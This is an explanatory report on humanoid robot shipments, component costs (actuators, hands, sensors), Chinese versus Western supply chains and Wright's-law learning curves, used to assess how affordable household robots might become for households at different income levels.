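# Humanoid robot costs and household adoption worldwide: what can be forecast

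## What exactly is being forecast, and where does the market stand?

A humanoid robot has a torso, two arms and usually two legs, and is built to work in places designed for people. Because it is about human size, it could in principle use stairs, door handles, worktops and brooms as they are. Chinese firms make nearly all the humanoids on the market, and two of them, AgiBot and Unitree, make more than half. The industry shipped somewhere between 13,000 and 18,000 worldwide in 2025, and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026. Prices run from a few thousand dollars to well over a hundred thousand. Makers present the machines as future household goods, but hardly any households have one yet.

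A general-purpose robot is one that can do many different household tasks, whatever its shape. A wheeled base with two arms would qualify if it could cook, load a washing machine and clear a floor, but a humanoid that only dances on a stage would not. Sales figures cover humanoids, while a family deciding whether to buy would care about the tasks, so a steep rise in shipments is weak evidence of how close a useful household robot is.

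### From parts to ownership

People use a robot's "cost" to mean at least four different sums. The bill of materials, or BOM, is the cost of all the parts in one robot. The unit cost is what the maker spends to produce one robot, including parts, assembly labour and factory overheads. The price is what the buyer pays, and the gross margin is the share of the price left after subtracting the unit cost. The cost of ownership is the purchase price plus repairs, electricity, subscriptions, finance and replacement, expressed per year.

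A hypothetical example shows how much these measures can differ. If parts cost $10,000 and labour and overheads cost $3,000, the unit cost is $13,000. At a gross margin of 35%, the price is 13,000 ÷ 0.65, or $20,000. If the robot lasts five years and needs $2,000 a year in repairs, power and software, owning it costs the family $6,000 a year, including the purchase price spread over those five years. If the cost of parts halves and nothing else changes, the price falls by 38%, to about $12,300, but the yearly cost of ownership falls by only 26%. Even accurate news of a steep fall in parts costs can therefore suggest a larger saving than households would see.

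Analysts mostly publish a fifth number, the average selling price, which is revenue divided by the number of robots sold. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) cites figures from the market researcher IDC showing that nearly 25,000 humanoids sold for a little over $740 million in the first half of 2026. The average was just under $30,000, down from about $37,000 a year earlier, which looks like a price cut of a fifth.

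*Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025* (Tarre, 2026) gives IDC's figures for the whole of 2025 as about 18,000 robots and $440 million, or roughly $24,400 each. If the first half of that year averaged $37,000, the second half must have averaged about $20,000, and the average then rose by almost half in early 2026. Unless IDC revised its 2025 numbers in between, the most likely cause is a change in the mix of cheap and expensive models sold. A surge in sales of small, cheap robots in one half-year can lower the average even if no model gets cheaper.

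The word "sold" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to orders or deliveries. Matrix Robotics, a Shanghai start-up that charges about $99,000 for its robot, had roughly 1,000 orders by June 2026 but had made only a few hundred machines, according to Fortune (2026). Unitree (2026) said that January that it had produced more than 6,500 humanoids in 2025 and delivered more than 5,500 to end customers, and that its orders exceeded its deliveries. Shipment counts cover robots that have left the maker for a customer, but they don't measure how many are still in use later. The number of households that own a robot is smaller still, since a rental company can hold hundreds of them.

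The ownership rate, meaning the share of households that have a humanoid robot, is tiny even under generous assumptions. If every humanoid shipped in 2025 and the first nine months of 2026 had gone to a separate home, about one in 40,000 of the world's more than two billion households would have one.

### Four links

A forecast of what share of households will own a robot by a given year combines four forecasts. Makers' costs have to fall. Makers then have to pass the savings on through lower prices, which depends on competition and the margins they want. The robot has to do enough useful work, safely and without constant human help, in a home like the buyer's. And the household has to have the money or credit to buy the robot and pay for its upkeep.

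Adoption stops if any one of the four links fails. If a forecaster gave each link a 70% chance of holding by a certain date and treated them as independent, the chance of all four holding would be 24%. The links are not independent, which raises that chance, because a robot that does useful work sells in larger numbers, and larger numbers tend to bring costs down. But most confident claims about household robots rest on falling costs, which by themselves address only the first link.

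### Three households

Ability to pay means nothing until somebody's income is on the table. Three reference households cover most of the range.

The poorest of the three households lives at the World Bank's extreme poverty line, which the Bank raised in June 2025 to $3.00 per person per day. (Its line is $4.20 for lower-middle-income countries and $8.30 for upper-middle-income countries.) These figures are in purchasing-power dollars at 2021 prices. A purchasing-power dollar is the amount of local money that buys what one dollar buys in the United States. In poor countries, where rent, food and services are cheaper, that amount exchanges for much less than one US dollar. The middle household is typical of a lower-middle-income country such as India, and lives on an assumed $7 per person per day. The third is in the poorest fifth of a rich country, here the United States, and has an assumed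 cash income of $20,000 a year.

| Reference household | People | Per person per day, purchasing power | Per year, purchasing power | Per year, market exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth, rich country | 2 | $27 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Typical, lower-middle-income country | 4 | $7 | about $10,200 | about $2,900 |
| Extreme poverty line | 4 | $3 | about $4,400 | about $1,250 |

The last column divides purchasing-power income by 3.5 for both of the poorer households. The true factor varies with the country and the exchange rate, from perhaps 2.5 to more than 4. American prices have risen by about a fifth since 2021, so the $3.00 line would be nearer $3.60 in today's money. These working figures are accurate to within roughly a quarter.

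The market-dollar income column matters because motors, chips and batteries trade across borders, and a family in India or Malawi pays for them in market dollars. Hired help is paid local wages, so the purchasing-power column matters too, and it is the better guide to how the family lives. At IDC's average price of just under $30,000, a humanoid would take all of the American household's income for a year and a half, the middle household's for about ten years, and the poorest household's for about twenty-four. An error of a quarter in any of these incomes would not change the comparison much.

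### How many robots

In the most recent count, the market-research firm Counterpoint Research found that more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first three quarters, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), published on 4 December. In its own release for the first half (Counterpoint Research, 2026), the firm counted more than 22,000 shipments and projected more than 50,000 for the year.

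Other shipment counts for the first half of 2026 vary widely, with the highest more than twice the lowest. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) carried an estimate of about 19,100 from the research firm Smart Analytics Global, and IDC counted nearly 25,000. Chinese industry bodies give higher figures. The Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance claimed more than 30,000 from Chinese vendors alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The highest figure, more than 40,000, comes from an industry committee's report at a robot conference in Beijing, cited in Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026).

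The three research firms also published figures for the two leading makers. TechNode (2026) reported the Smart Analytics numbers. The figures below are rounded, and the "all others" column is what remains after subtracting the two leading makers from the total.

| First half of 2026 | AgiBot | Unitree | All others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 | 19,100 |
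| Counterpoint Research | 9,700 | 7,000 | 5,300 | 22,000 |
| IDC | 8,600 | 5,000 | 11,400 | 25,000 |

IDC reports the largest total but the smallest number for Unitree. Its extra robots all come from smaller makers, and it finds about twice as many of these makers as the other two firms do. This is probably because IDC defines humanoids more broadly. Its 2025 count included machines of "human-like or semi-human form", and Tarre's account of it lists wheeled humanoids as a separate category, sold to warehouses, factories and data-collection centres. Unitree excludes its wheeled two-armed robots from its humanoid figure, and in its January statement it advised against adding different types together.

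Analysts also differ in which events they count. A Morgan Stanley forecast relayed by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) included only sales to outside customers, leaving out prototypes, trials and robots that makers keep. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* describes its 2025 figure as "installations", but its projection of 210% growth to 50,000 shipments in 2026 only works if those 16,000 units are counted as shipments.

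Estimates differ partly because researchers don't know how many robots were shipped. Unitree, one of the two biggest firms in the business, says it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025. The research firm Omdia had estimated about 4,200, nearly a quarter below that (Shen, *Unitree says 2025 humanoid robot shipments topped 5,500, beating forecasts*). Omdia's total for the year, more than 13,000 according to Fortune (2026), is at the bottom of the range for 2025. The China research institute MERICS is close to it, with 12,800 made in China, or about 90% of the world total. Counterpoint and IDC give higher estimates of 16,000 and 18,000.

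Shipment counts differ, but in all of them shipments roughly tripled or more in a year and the total remains in the tens of thousands. The disagreement therefore matters less for a forecast of household ownership than for learning-curve calculations, which depend on cumulative production.

### Who buys them

Chinese vendors shipped 95% of the world's humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, and Chinese customers took about 78%, according to IDC figures reported by Koetsier. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) presents the second figure as China's share of shipments, which is hard to reconcile with the first unless it refers to buyers. American makers ship far fewer robots. IDC estimated that Apptronik, Figure AI and Agility Robotics each shipped tens of units in 2025, mostly for pilots, while Tesla's robot was still in internal testing.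 Omdia's estimates for Figure AI and Tesla were slightly higher, at a few hundred or fewer each.

Most of the robots go to people who want to study them, train them or show them off. Counterpoint put entertainment and performance, together with data production and research, at more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026. ("Data production" means moving robots through tasks, often under human control, to record examples their software can learn from.) Service and guidance took about 19%, manufacturing 13% and warehousing and logistics 5%. IDC uses different categories but also found that most robots, 69%, went to labs, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, down from 83.8% a year earlier. Entertainment was the largest use by revenue in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots*.

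The market is shifting towards robots for parks, shops and other public venues, which accounted for most of the third quarter's growth, according to Counterpoint data reported in 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reports that AgiBot's share fell from 43% to 28.8% over the same period, so newer sellers are finding customers too.

Counterpoint's breakdown of shipments has no category for homes. Its named uses add up to at least 97%, which leaves at most about 3% of shipments, or some 660 robots in six months, for households and everything else. The research category may also include a few hobbyists. Makers that target homes don't always offer housework. UBTECH, another large Chinese maker, has launched a household brand for companionship, education and entertainment.

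Smart Analytics Global gives a very different account of buyers, putting industrial and commercial applications above 70% of first-half shipments, up from about 50% a year before. That would mean more than 13,000 robots. But "commercial" is a broad term, and may well include robots that greet hotel guests or that malls rent for a weekend, which Counterpoint would count as service or entertainment.

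The founder of LinkerBot, a Chinese maker of robot hands, told Bloomberg in October 2026 that only a few thousand humanoids do real work. LinkerBot has a commercial interest in that view because, as Nukta explains, it offers its hands to factories that would rather fit them to existing robot arms than buy a whole humanoid. But Counterpoint's data suggest the same order of magnitude. Manufacturing and logistics together took 18% of 22,000 humanoids in half a year, or just under 4,000, and some of those were surely on trial. MERICS cites an assessment that humanoids in Chinese factories are still "only half as efficient as humans". Chinese factories use many robots of other shapes. In 2025 the country made 556,000 industrial robots, or about 43 for every humanoid, and most were fixed machines with a single purpose.

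## Where does the money in a humanoid robot go?

Motorised joints, called actuators, account for about half of what a maker spends on parts for a humanoid robot. Each one usually combines a motor, a gearbox, a position sensor and drive electronics in one unit. A typical factory robot arm has six actuators. Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, has 28 in its body, and the latest version has 50 more in its hands.

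McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* (April 2026) divides the bill of materials into five main groups. The last column below applies each group's share to a robot with $35,000 of parts, the figure for a Chinese-built humanoid in Bank of America Institute's *Physical AI, part 2* (2026).

| Group | Examples | Share of BOM | On a $35,000 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
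| Actuators | Motors, gearboxes, screws | 40–60% | $14,000–21,000 |
| Sensing | Cameras, balance and force sensors | 10–20% | $3,500–7,000 |
| Computing and control | AI computer, joint controllers | 10–15% | $3,500–5,250 |
| Structure | Frame, limbs, covers | 5–10% | $1,750–3,500 |
| Battery | Cells and their electronics | 5–10% | $1,750–3,500 |

Wiring, cooling and other small items make up the remaining 10 to 15%.

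Other analysts also put actuators at about half the cost. *Race to Infinite Labor* (Sparenblek, Dorsheimer and colleagues, 2026), a report from the investment bank William Blair, cites Tesla's own figure of 56% for Optimus. RoboticsTomorrow's *Joint actuators* cites estimates from the research firm Interact Analysis of more than 30% in elaborate robots with five-fingered hands and high-end sensors, and more than 50% in some basic ones. The difference makes sense, since elaborate hands and sensors add to the other costs.

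Actuators account for half the cost of a humanoid's parts, so halving the price of actuators would cut the total by a quarter. Even free computers and batteries would save only 15 to 25%, so cheaper chips and batteries matter much less to the price of a humanoid than to the price of a phone or an electric car.

Computers and batteries are also parts that other industries already make in huge numbers. Most humanoid makers buy a ready-made AI computer, often from Nvidia's Jetson series, and add controllers designed for cars or factory machines. Tesla adapts the computer from its cars. Morgan Stanley's breakdown of the second-generation Optimus, reproduced by Live in the Future, puts the head, with its cameras and computer, at $2,100, or 4% of the total, and the battery at only $300, or 0.5%. Applying McKinsey's battery share to the same robot gives at least $2,750. Morgan Stanley's $300 works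 out at $130 per kilowatt-hour, which is plausible for cells bought in bulk but leaves little for the casing, cooling and protective electronics that turn cells into a pack.

### How a joint works

Electric motors spin fast but produce little torque, or turning force, while a robot's shoulder has to turn slowly with a lot of torque. Holding a 10 kg weight at the end of a 60 cm arm takes about 60 newton-metres, not counting the weight of the arm. A gearbox with a ratio of 100 to 1 multiplies the motor's torque by 100 and divides its speed by 100, so the motor has to supply only 0.6 newton-metres, ignoring friction. With a 10 to 1 gearbox, it has to supply 6 newton-metres.

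A motor's torque is roughly proportional to the current through its windings, and the heat in the windings rises with the square of the current. With the 10 to 1 gearbox, the same motor would need ten times the current and give off a hundred times the heat. Designers can either pay for a sophisticated gearbox or use a simple one with a much stronger motor and deal with the heat.

A strain-wave gear, also called a harmonic drive, achieves a high gear ratio in a small space by bending a thin steel cup with teeth around its rim. An oval plug on the motor shaft turns inside the cup and presses the cup's teeth into a rigid outer ring at two opposite points. The ring has two more teeth than the cup, so each turn of the motor moves the cup back by two teeth. If the cup has 200 teeth, the motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint. Many teeth engage at once, which leaves almost no play between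 them and makes the joint very precise.

The hard part is making a steel cup that can bend millions of times without cracking. *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026) describes a process of about 13 steps, with hours of heat treatment and tolerances of a few microns. The company Harmonic Drive took decades to perfect it. The Chinese maker Leaderdrive has been trying for more than 20 years, and many in the industry still consider it less reliable.

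A quasi-direct drive has a strong motor and a gearbox with a ratio below about 20 to 1. The gearbox is usually planetary, with a central gear that drives several smaller gears around the inside of a toothed ring. Many factories can cut these gears on standard machines. The joint also gives way when somebody pushes it, which is useful in a home with children. Unitree chose this design, while most of its competitors stayed with strain-wave gears.

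Knees and ankles carry the most weight, and some makers move them with a rod that extends and retracts. A motor drives the rod through a planetary roller screw, a threaded shaft inside a nut with threaded rollers between them. The rollers spread the load over many lines of contact, so the screw can absorb the shock of a footstep. If the screw advances 5 millimetres per turn, one newton-metre of torque produces about 1,250 newtons of push, enough to lift 128 kg, ignoring friction. Few firms make roller screws to this standard, and McKinsey considers them even more likely to be in short supply than strain-wave gears.

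| | Strain-wave gear | Quasi-direct drive | Planetary roller screw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High | Up to 80% lower | High |
| Efficiency | 85–90% | 95–98% | Good, since the threads roll instead of sliding |
| Precision | Very high | Lower, with some play between the teeth | High |
| Motor heat under load | Low | High | Low |
| Manufacture | Hard, with about 13 steps | Easy, on standard machines | Hard, with few suppliers and long waits |

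The cost and efficiency figures come from Knuhtsen and colleagues. The most efficient design is also the one that overheats. Efficiency is the share of the motor's work that gets through the gears, and simple gears lose less to friction. But a robot holding a pot still at arm's length does no mechanical work, so all the electricity it uses to keep the arm up becomes heat.

Early versions of Unitree's G1, a small humanoid, could hold 2 or 3 kg with bent arms for two or three minutes, and then needed about half an hour to cool down. Unitree has since improved the motors and cooling, and the G1 can now carry 5 kg with bent arms for 10 to 15 minutes, or hold it with its arms outstretched for about one minute. That is enough to move light boxes around a warehouse with regular breaks, but a basket of wet laundry can easily weigh more than 5 kg.

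Many robots combine actuator designs. Optimus has 14 rotary actuators and 14 linear ones, and Sparenblek and colleagues describe strain-wave gears in the shoulders, elbows, waist and hips, with roller screws lower down. According to Interact Analysis, most makers agree on strain-wave gears for the arms but not on what to use in the legs. Until they agree, suppliers have little reason to build large production lines for any one design.

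### Hands and touch

Hands are expensive because they need many joints in a small space. Morgan Stanley estimates that the second-generation Optimus's two hands cost $9,500, or 17% of the robot's bill of materials. Together they contain 12 actuators, so each actuator, with its share of the sensors and structure, costs about $790.

The third generation has 50 hand actuators. Counterpoint Research's *Tesla to Leverage EV Experience and Chinese Partners to Ace Humanoids Market* estimates that the whole robot costs more than $60,000 to make in the second half of 2026, and that the hands account for nearly 20% of the cost of parts. That suggests roughly $12,000 for the hands, or $240 per actuator. If the two estimates are comparable, Tesla has quadrupled the number of hand actuators for about a quarter more money. Tesla cancelled an unveiling planned for April 2026 and delayed production, and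 Elon Musk said that the hand actuators needed more revisions.

Hands also wear out. Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), a study by another consulting firm, estimates that advanced robotic hands last less than a year in high-volume use. A family would use them less heavily than a factory does, but replacing a $9,500 pair even every three years would cost more than $3,000 a year.

A hand also has to sense how hard it is gripping. The best force sensors measure push along three directions and twist around three axes, usually by detecting tiny distortions in a piece of metal. A load in one direction slightly disturbs the readings for the others, so the maker has to apply known loads to each sensor and record the corrections, which is mostly manual work. Cars and phones don't need these sensors, so no larger industry has paid for factories to make them, whereas larger industries did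 so for cameras and batteries.

Touch sensors for fingertips are at an even earlier stage. Start-ups and research groups make most of them, and no standard design has emerged. Roland Berger's analysts think a hand would need more than 100 sensors to match human touch.

### Why the estimates differ so much

CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that robots have no standard bill of materials and that data on their supply chains are poor. Analysts have to build their own, and their methods differ widely.

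McKinsey gives a typical range of $30,000 to $150,000 without explaining how it arrived at those figures. Sparenblek and colleagues put today's average at roughly $100,000 but note that makers disclose little.

Morgan Stanley has a detailed cost estimate for one robot, the second-generation Optimus, of about $55,000. The breakdown circulates second-hand, and Miller (2026), in *Understanding the Costs Behind Tesla's Humanoid Robot Optimus*, repeats the total and the main items. Tesla does not sell the robot to outsiders, so the bank's analysts presumably worked from published specifications and suppliers' prices. OODA Loop's *World to host 3 billion humanoid robots by 2060* quotes a similar figure from Bank of America, $50,000 to $60,000, which gives the estimate some support. Morgan Stanley's own public summary, *Humanoids* (2025), has no parts list. It gives a cost of around $200,000 for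 a humanoid in rich countries in 2024, but discusses it as a price, so the figure probably includes much more than parts.

Bank of America's $35,000 figure is for a typical robot. It is a projection for the end of 2025 that assumes most of the parts come from China, according to Outlook Business' *Humanoid Robots Could Cost Just $13,000 by 2035*. The bank's own page gives $90,000 to $100,000 for robots at the pilot stage, before makers settle on standard parts.

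The lowest estimate, $8,976 for Unitree's G1, uses the best method. Knuhtsen and colleagues, who work with the research firm SemiAnalysis, examined the robot's design, spoke to manufacturers of every component and checked items with several buyers and sellers.

| Who made the estimate | Which robot | Cost of parts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | Typical humanoids | $30,000–150,000 | No method given |
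| Sparenblek and colleagues | Average humanoid | about $100,000 | Limited company disclosures |
| Morgan Stanley, in Live in the Future | Tesla Optimus, second generation | about $55,000 | Part-by-part estimate |
| Bank of America Institute | Typical Chinese-built robot, 2025 | about $35,000 | Projection with mostly Chinese parts |
| Knuhtsen and colleagues | Unitree G1 | $8,976 | Design study checked with suppliers |

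Size explains a large part of the gap between Optimus and the G1. Tesla's published design is about 173 cm tall and weighs 73 kg, while the G1 is about 130 cm and 35 kg. The torque a joint needs grows with the weight it moves and the length of the limb. The G1 has about 48% of Optimus's weight and 75% of its height, so its joints need about 36% of the torque. Roland Berger projects a similar ratio for the cost of parts in 2035, at $3,900 for a small robot, or about 35% of the $11,000 for a full-sized one.

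Dividing the Optimus estimate by 2.8 gives about $19,500, which is still more than twice the G1's figure. The remaining gap is probably partly because the basic G1 has no working fingers, can lift much less than a person can, and uses quasi-direct drives, which are far cheaper than strain-wave gears and roller screws. Unitree probably also saves money by making its own motors, gearboxes, depth cameras and lidars (sensors that measure distance with laser light), which most of its Chinese competitors buy.

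Making parts in-house saves money, but it also changes which costs the BOM includes. Suppose a maker buys a joint for $500, of which $300 covers the supplier's materials, $120 covers its labour and machinery, and $80 is profit. If the maker produces the joint itself, the BOM falls by $200, but the maker saves only the $80 profit, because it still pays for labour and machinery under another line of the accounts. Knuhtsen and colleagues' 67% gross margin on a price of $27,300 leaves about $9,000 for costs, which is almost exactly their BOM. Their margin therefore seems to leave out assembly labour and factory overheads.

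McKinsey's typical range starts at more than three times the G1's cost, so it describes the more ambitious robots better than the ones that sell in large numbers. But the ambitious robots may be the better guide for housework. Adding a pair of hands at Morgan Stanley's estimate of $9,500 would double the G1's cost, and the robot would still be the height of a child. About $9,000 is a fair estimate for a small humanoid without hands, while Bank of America's $35,000 is a more sensible starting point for one with hands and an adult's reach.

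For the typical family in a lower-middle-income country, $9,000 of parts is about three years' income, and $35,000 is about twelve.

### Chinese and Western parts

Knuhtsen and colleagues report that Chinese components can cost 20 to 40% less than Western equivalents. The gap is wider for parts inside the actuators. Leaderdrive's strain-wave gears sometimes cost a third as much as Harmonic Drive's, and Unitree's in-house motors can cost as little as 30 to 40% as much as equivalent Western ones.

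SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* finds that a complete robot arm of a common type costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China. The largest gap is for Optimus. Robohorizon's *The Real Humanoid Robot War Is Fought in the Supply Chain* (2026) puts its parts at $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them, 2.8 times as much, based on an analysis that it says McKinsey cited. Trader Joe's *Humanoid Buy #2* (2026) attributes almost the same figures to Morgan Stanley, so both probably come from one estimate. It is unclear why the bank would have both $46,000 and $55,000 for the same robot, but it may have assumed a different mix of suppliers.

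That ratio of 2.8 looks too high, and one between 2 and 2.5 is more plausible. If half of the Chinese bill goes on actuator parts that cost three times as much elsewhere, and the other half on parts that cost 1.5 times as much, the whole robot would cost 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as much, close to the figure for the arm. To reach 2.8, almost 90% of the bill would have to go on the parts that cost three times as much.

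Much of China's advantage comes from its electric-car industry, which uses similar motors, magnets, bearings and power electronics. McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* puts the country's share of world capacity at 90% for the permanent magnets in the motors, 40% each for precision bearings and position sensors, and 30% for drive electronics. Sparenblek and colleagues estimate that each humanoid needs 2 to 3.5 kg of these magnets, and that American makers buy 50 to 70% of their actuators and related parts from Chinese suppliers. A Chinese robot maker's suppliers can also be just a few hours away by train and provide samples the same or the next day, while a Western company may wait more than three months for a custom motor and gearbox.

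American policy could force makers to pay the higher price for parts. TrendForce, a market-research firm, reported that the Federal Communications Commission announced plans on 28 July 2026 to restrict imports of new foreign-made humanoids. In its study, Roland Berger expects existing trade rules to raise the cost of critical parts by two to three times where makers can't use Chinese suppliers. The robots available to the poorest fifth of American households could then cost twice as much to build as those sold in India or Malawi, unless those countries adopt similar rules.

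### What wheels would save

The legs are the most expensive part of Optimus in Morgan Stanley's breakdown, at $21,300 of the $55,000 total. A wheeled base would replace them with motorised wheels, a heavy frame to stop the robot tipping over, and a column to raise and lower the torso so it could reach the floor and a high shelf. No source gives a price for such a base for Optimus, but $3,000 is a reasonable assumption.

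The saving would be $21,300 − $3,000 = $18,300, which would cut the parts bill by a third, to $36,700. If the base cost twice as much, the bill would still fall by 28%. At a gross margin of 35%, with labour and overheads unchanged, the $18,300 saving would lower the price by about $28,000. The saving could be larger, because the breakdown lists the waist, pelvis and shoulders separately, at $15,600, and a wheeled robot might not need some of those joints.

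Replacing the legs saves less on a cheap robot. If legs made up the same share of the G1's cost, they would cost about $3,500, and replacing them with a $1,000 base would save $2,500. That is still most of a year's income for the typical family in a lower-middle-income country.

Wheels have other advantages in a home. A legged robot needs power just to stand and may fall on somebody if a joint fails, while a wheeled robot can stay upright with its motors off. But a wheeled robot can't climb stairs and needs fairly smooth floors. Many families at the extreme poverty line have an earth floor, cook outside and fetch water from a shared tap, so it would be least able to get around in the homes of the people who most need its lower price.

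## How do learning curves work, and how far can they be trusted?

Many forecasts of cheap humanoid robots rest on a rule that the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright published in 1936. Each time the total number of units ever made doubles, the cost of making another one falls by roughly the same percentage. The rule is now known as Wright's law, and the percentage is the learning rate. As a formula:

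cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)

Here a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Doubling production multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b).

Suppose makers have built 60,000 humanoids, roughly the number shipped by autumn 2026, and the next one costs $20,000 to produce. If b is 0.322, then 2^(−b) is 0.8 and the learning rate is 20%. The cost per robot would fall to $16,000 after 120,000 robots, $12,800 after 240,000 and $10,240 after 480,000. Each doubling saves fewer dollars and requires more robots than the last. If factories made a steady 60,000 a year, the first doubling would take one year, the second two and the third four. Costs keep falling quickly only if output keeps growing quickly, which is much easier for a new product than for an old one.

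### What makes the cost fall

Unit costs can fall for several reasons as production grows. Workers get faster and waste less. Bigger factories spread the cost of their machinery over more units and buy parts in bulk. Engineers redesign the product with fewer or simpler parts, and suppliers cut their prices, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the product. Wright studied only some of these causes. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), he looked at a fixed design and credited practised workers, better use of materials and better tools. Humanoid makers keep changing their designs, so much of their saving may come from redesign, which Wright left out.

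Cumulative production rises alongside all of these causes, so we can't tell from its correlation with cost which one is responsible. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) makes this point about research spending. A forecast based on output alone may go wrong unless research budgets grow at the same rate. A burst of investment could make robots cheaper before many are sold, while a sales boom for an unchanged design might lower costs less than the curve suggests. Lower costs can also lead to higher production, because people buy more of a product when its price falls.

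Two unrelated trends can produce a perfect learning curve. If cost falls by a steady percentage each year and cumulative production grows by a steady percentage, then b is the first rate divided by the second. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, found that solar panel prices fell at about 12.1% a year while cumulative production grew at 31.8%. That makes b 0.38, a learning rate of 23%. The result would be the same if the passage of time had caused the entire fall in price.

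The learning rate for milk is misleading. In the same data, milk production improved by 2% a year while cumulative output grew by only 0.7%, which gives a learning rate of 83%. Doubling output is unlikely to make dairies that much more efficient.

### How well have the forecasts done?

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas for forecasting costs on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy equipment, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. It fitted each formula to the data up to some past year, then forecast later years whose costs were already known, a method called hindcasting.

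Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but a generalised version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year regardless of production, was nearly as accurate. A formula based only on annual output did worse over short periods, which suggests that accumulated experience matters as well as factory size. A formula that combined Wright's law with a time trend fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it.

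Wright's and Moore's laws gave nearly the same forecasts because production of almost every technology in the data had grown at a fairly steady percentage rate. The forecasts would differ if a government bought a million robots to bring the cost down. The purchase would speed up the fall in cost under Wright's law but make no difference under Moore's. The data contain too few sudden changes in production to show which law is right.

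Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied how quickly forecasts go wrong. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Using only six years of data at a time, they made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. In their basic model, the squared error grows in proportion to

t + t²/m

where t is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes in the data. The first term comes from random shocks, which add up over time. The second comes from misjudging the trend, a mistake that the forecaster repeats every year. For a ten-year forecast from five yearly changes, the sum is 10 + 20 = 30. With forty yearly changes it is only 12.5. Actual errors were larger than the basic model implied, because a year of unusually fast or slow progress tended to be followed by another.

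Even with 33 yearly price changes to work from, Farmer and Lafond gave a 5% chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. They also excluded 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement, a fifth of the original set, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. Someone forecasting the cost of a new product doesn't know whether it will be like the ones they excluded.

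Lafond and colleagues extended this method to Wright's law, so a forecast gives a range of costs for a given amount of future production. They tested it on 51 technologies, and the errors were about as large as their formula predicted. Forecasters still use the model, for example in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026).

Their formula gives a rough range for humanoid costs. If robot costs are as volatile as solar prices, the data cover five yearly changes, and production keeps growing at its past rate, a ten-year forecast has a 95% range of about a factor of six in either direction. A central estimate of $10,000 would then have a range of $1,600 to $62,000. Forty years of data would narrow the range to a factor of just over three in either direction. The true range is wider than the formula gives because nobody knows how many robots will be made.

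Learning rates also vary widely. The table shows the rates calculated from some of Lafond and colleagues' values of b, and how much of the original cost would remain after ten doublings.

| Technology | b | Learning rate | Cost remaining after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.85 | 44% | 0.3% |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 0.68 | 38% | 0.9% |
| Solar panels | 0.38 | 23% | 7% |
| Black-and-white televisions | 0.37 | 23% | 8% |
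| Laser diodes | 0.27 | 17% | 15% |
| Primary aluminium | 0.21 | 13% | 24% |
| Wind turbines | 0.07 | 5% | 61% |

Early studies often found a learning rate of about 20%, which became a popular rule of thumb, but Lafond and colleagues think the examples in those studies were almost certainly a biased sample. Their own data have a similar problem because they come from curves that other researchers had chosen to publish.

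### Where the fall slows down

Under Wright's law, cost keeps falling towards zero, but a robot still needs metal, magnets and battery materials. Suppose that $1,000 of a $35,000 parts bill is raw material whose price never falls, and that the other $34,000 falls by 20% each time cumulative production doubles. After ten doublings the parts cost about $4,650, compared with $3,760 if the whole bill had fallen at that rate. After 16.6 doublings they cost $1,840 instead of $860, and raw material has grown from a small share of the cost to more than half.

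Engineers who price large projects usually assume slower learning than solar's. *The International Linear Collider Technical Design Report* (2013), a plan for a particle accelerator, gives expected learning rates of roughly 5 to 15% for the machine's components. For one component, it uses 10% for labour and 5% for materials.

The other limit comes from parts that other industries already buy in huge numbers. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world makes 7 billion cameras a year, and that a million humanoids a year would need less than 0.1% of them. Humanoid production could double many times without noticeably adding to cumulative camera production, so any fall in camera prices will come from production for phones and cars.

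Even gearboxes are already made in large numbers, so their cost would fall less than a count of humanoids suggests. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories make about 12 million strain-wave gears a year and that a typical humanoid uses 12. Ten doublings of cumulative humanoid production, from 60,000 to about 61 million, would therefore require about 740 million more gears. If factories have already made 100 million, which is only a guess, cumulative gear production would grow to 8.4 times its current level, or just over three doublings. At a 20% learning rate, gears would become 50% cheaper, whereas counting robots instead of gears would predict a fall of 89%. The cost of parts that only humanoids use, such as dexterous hands, could fall further.

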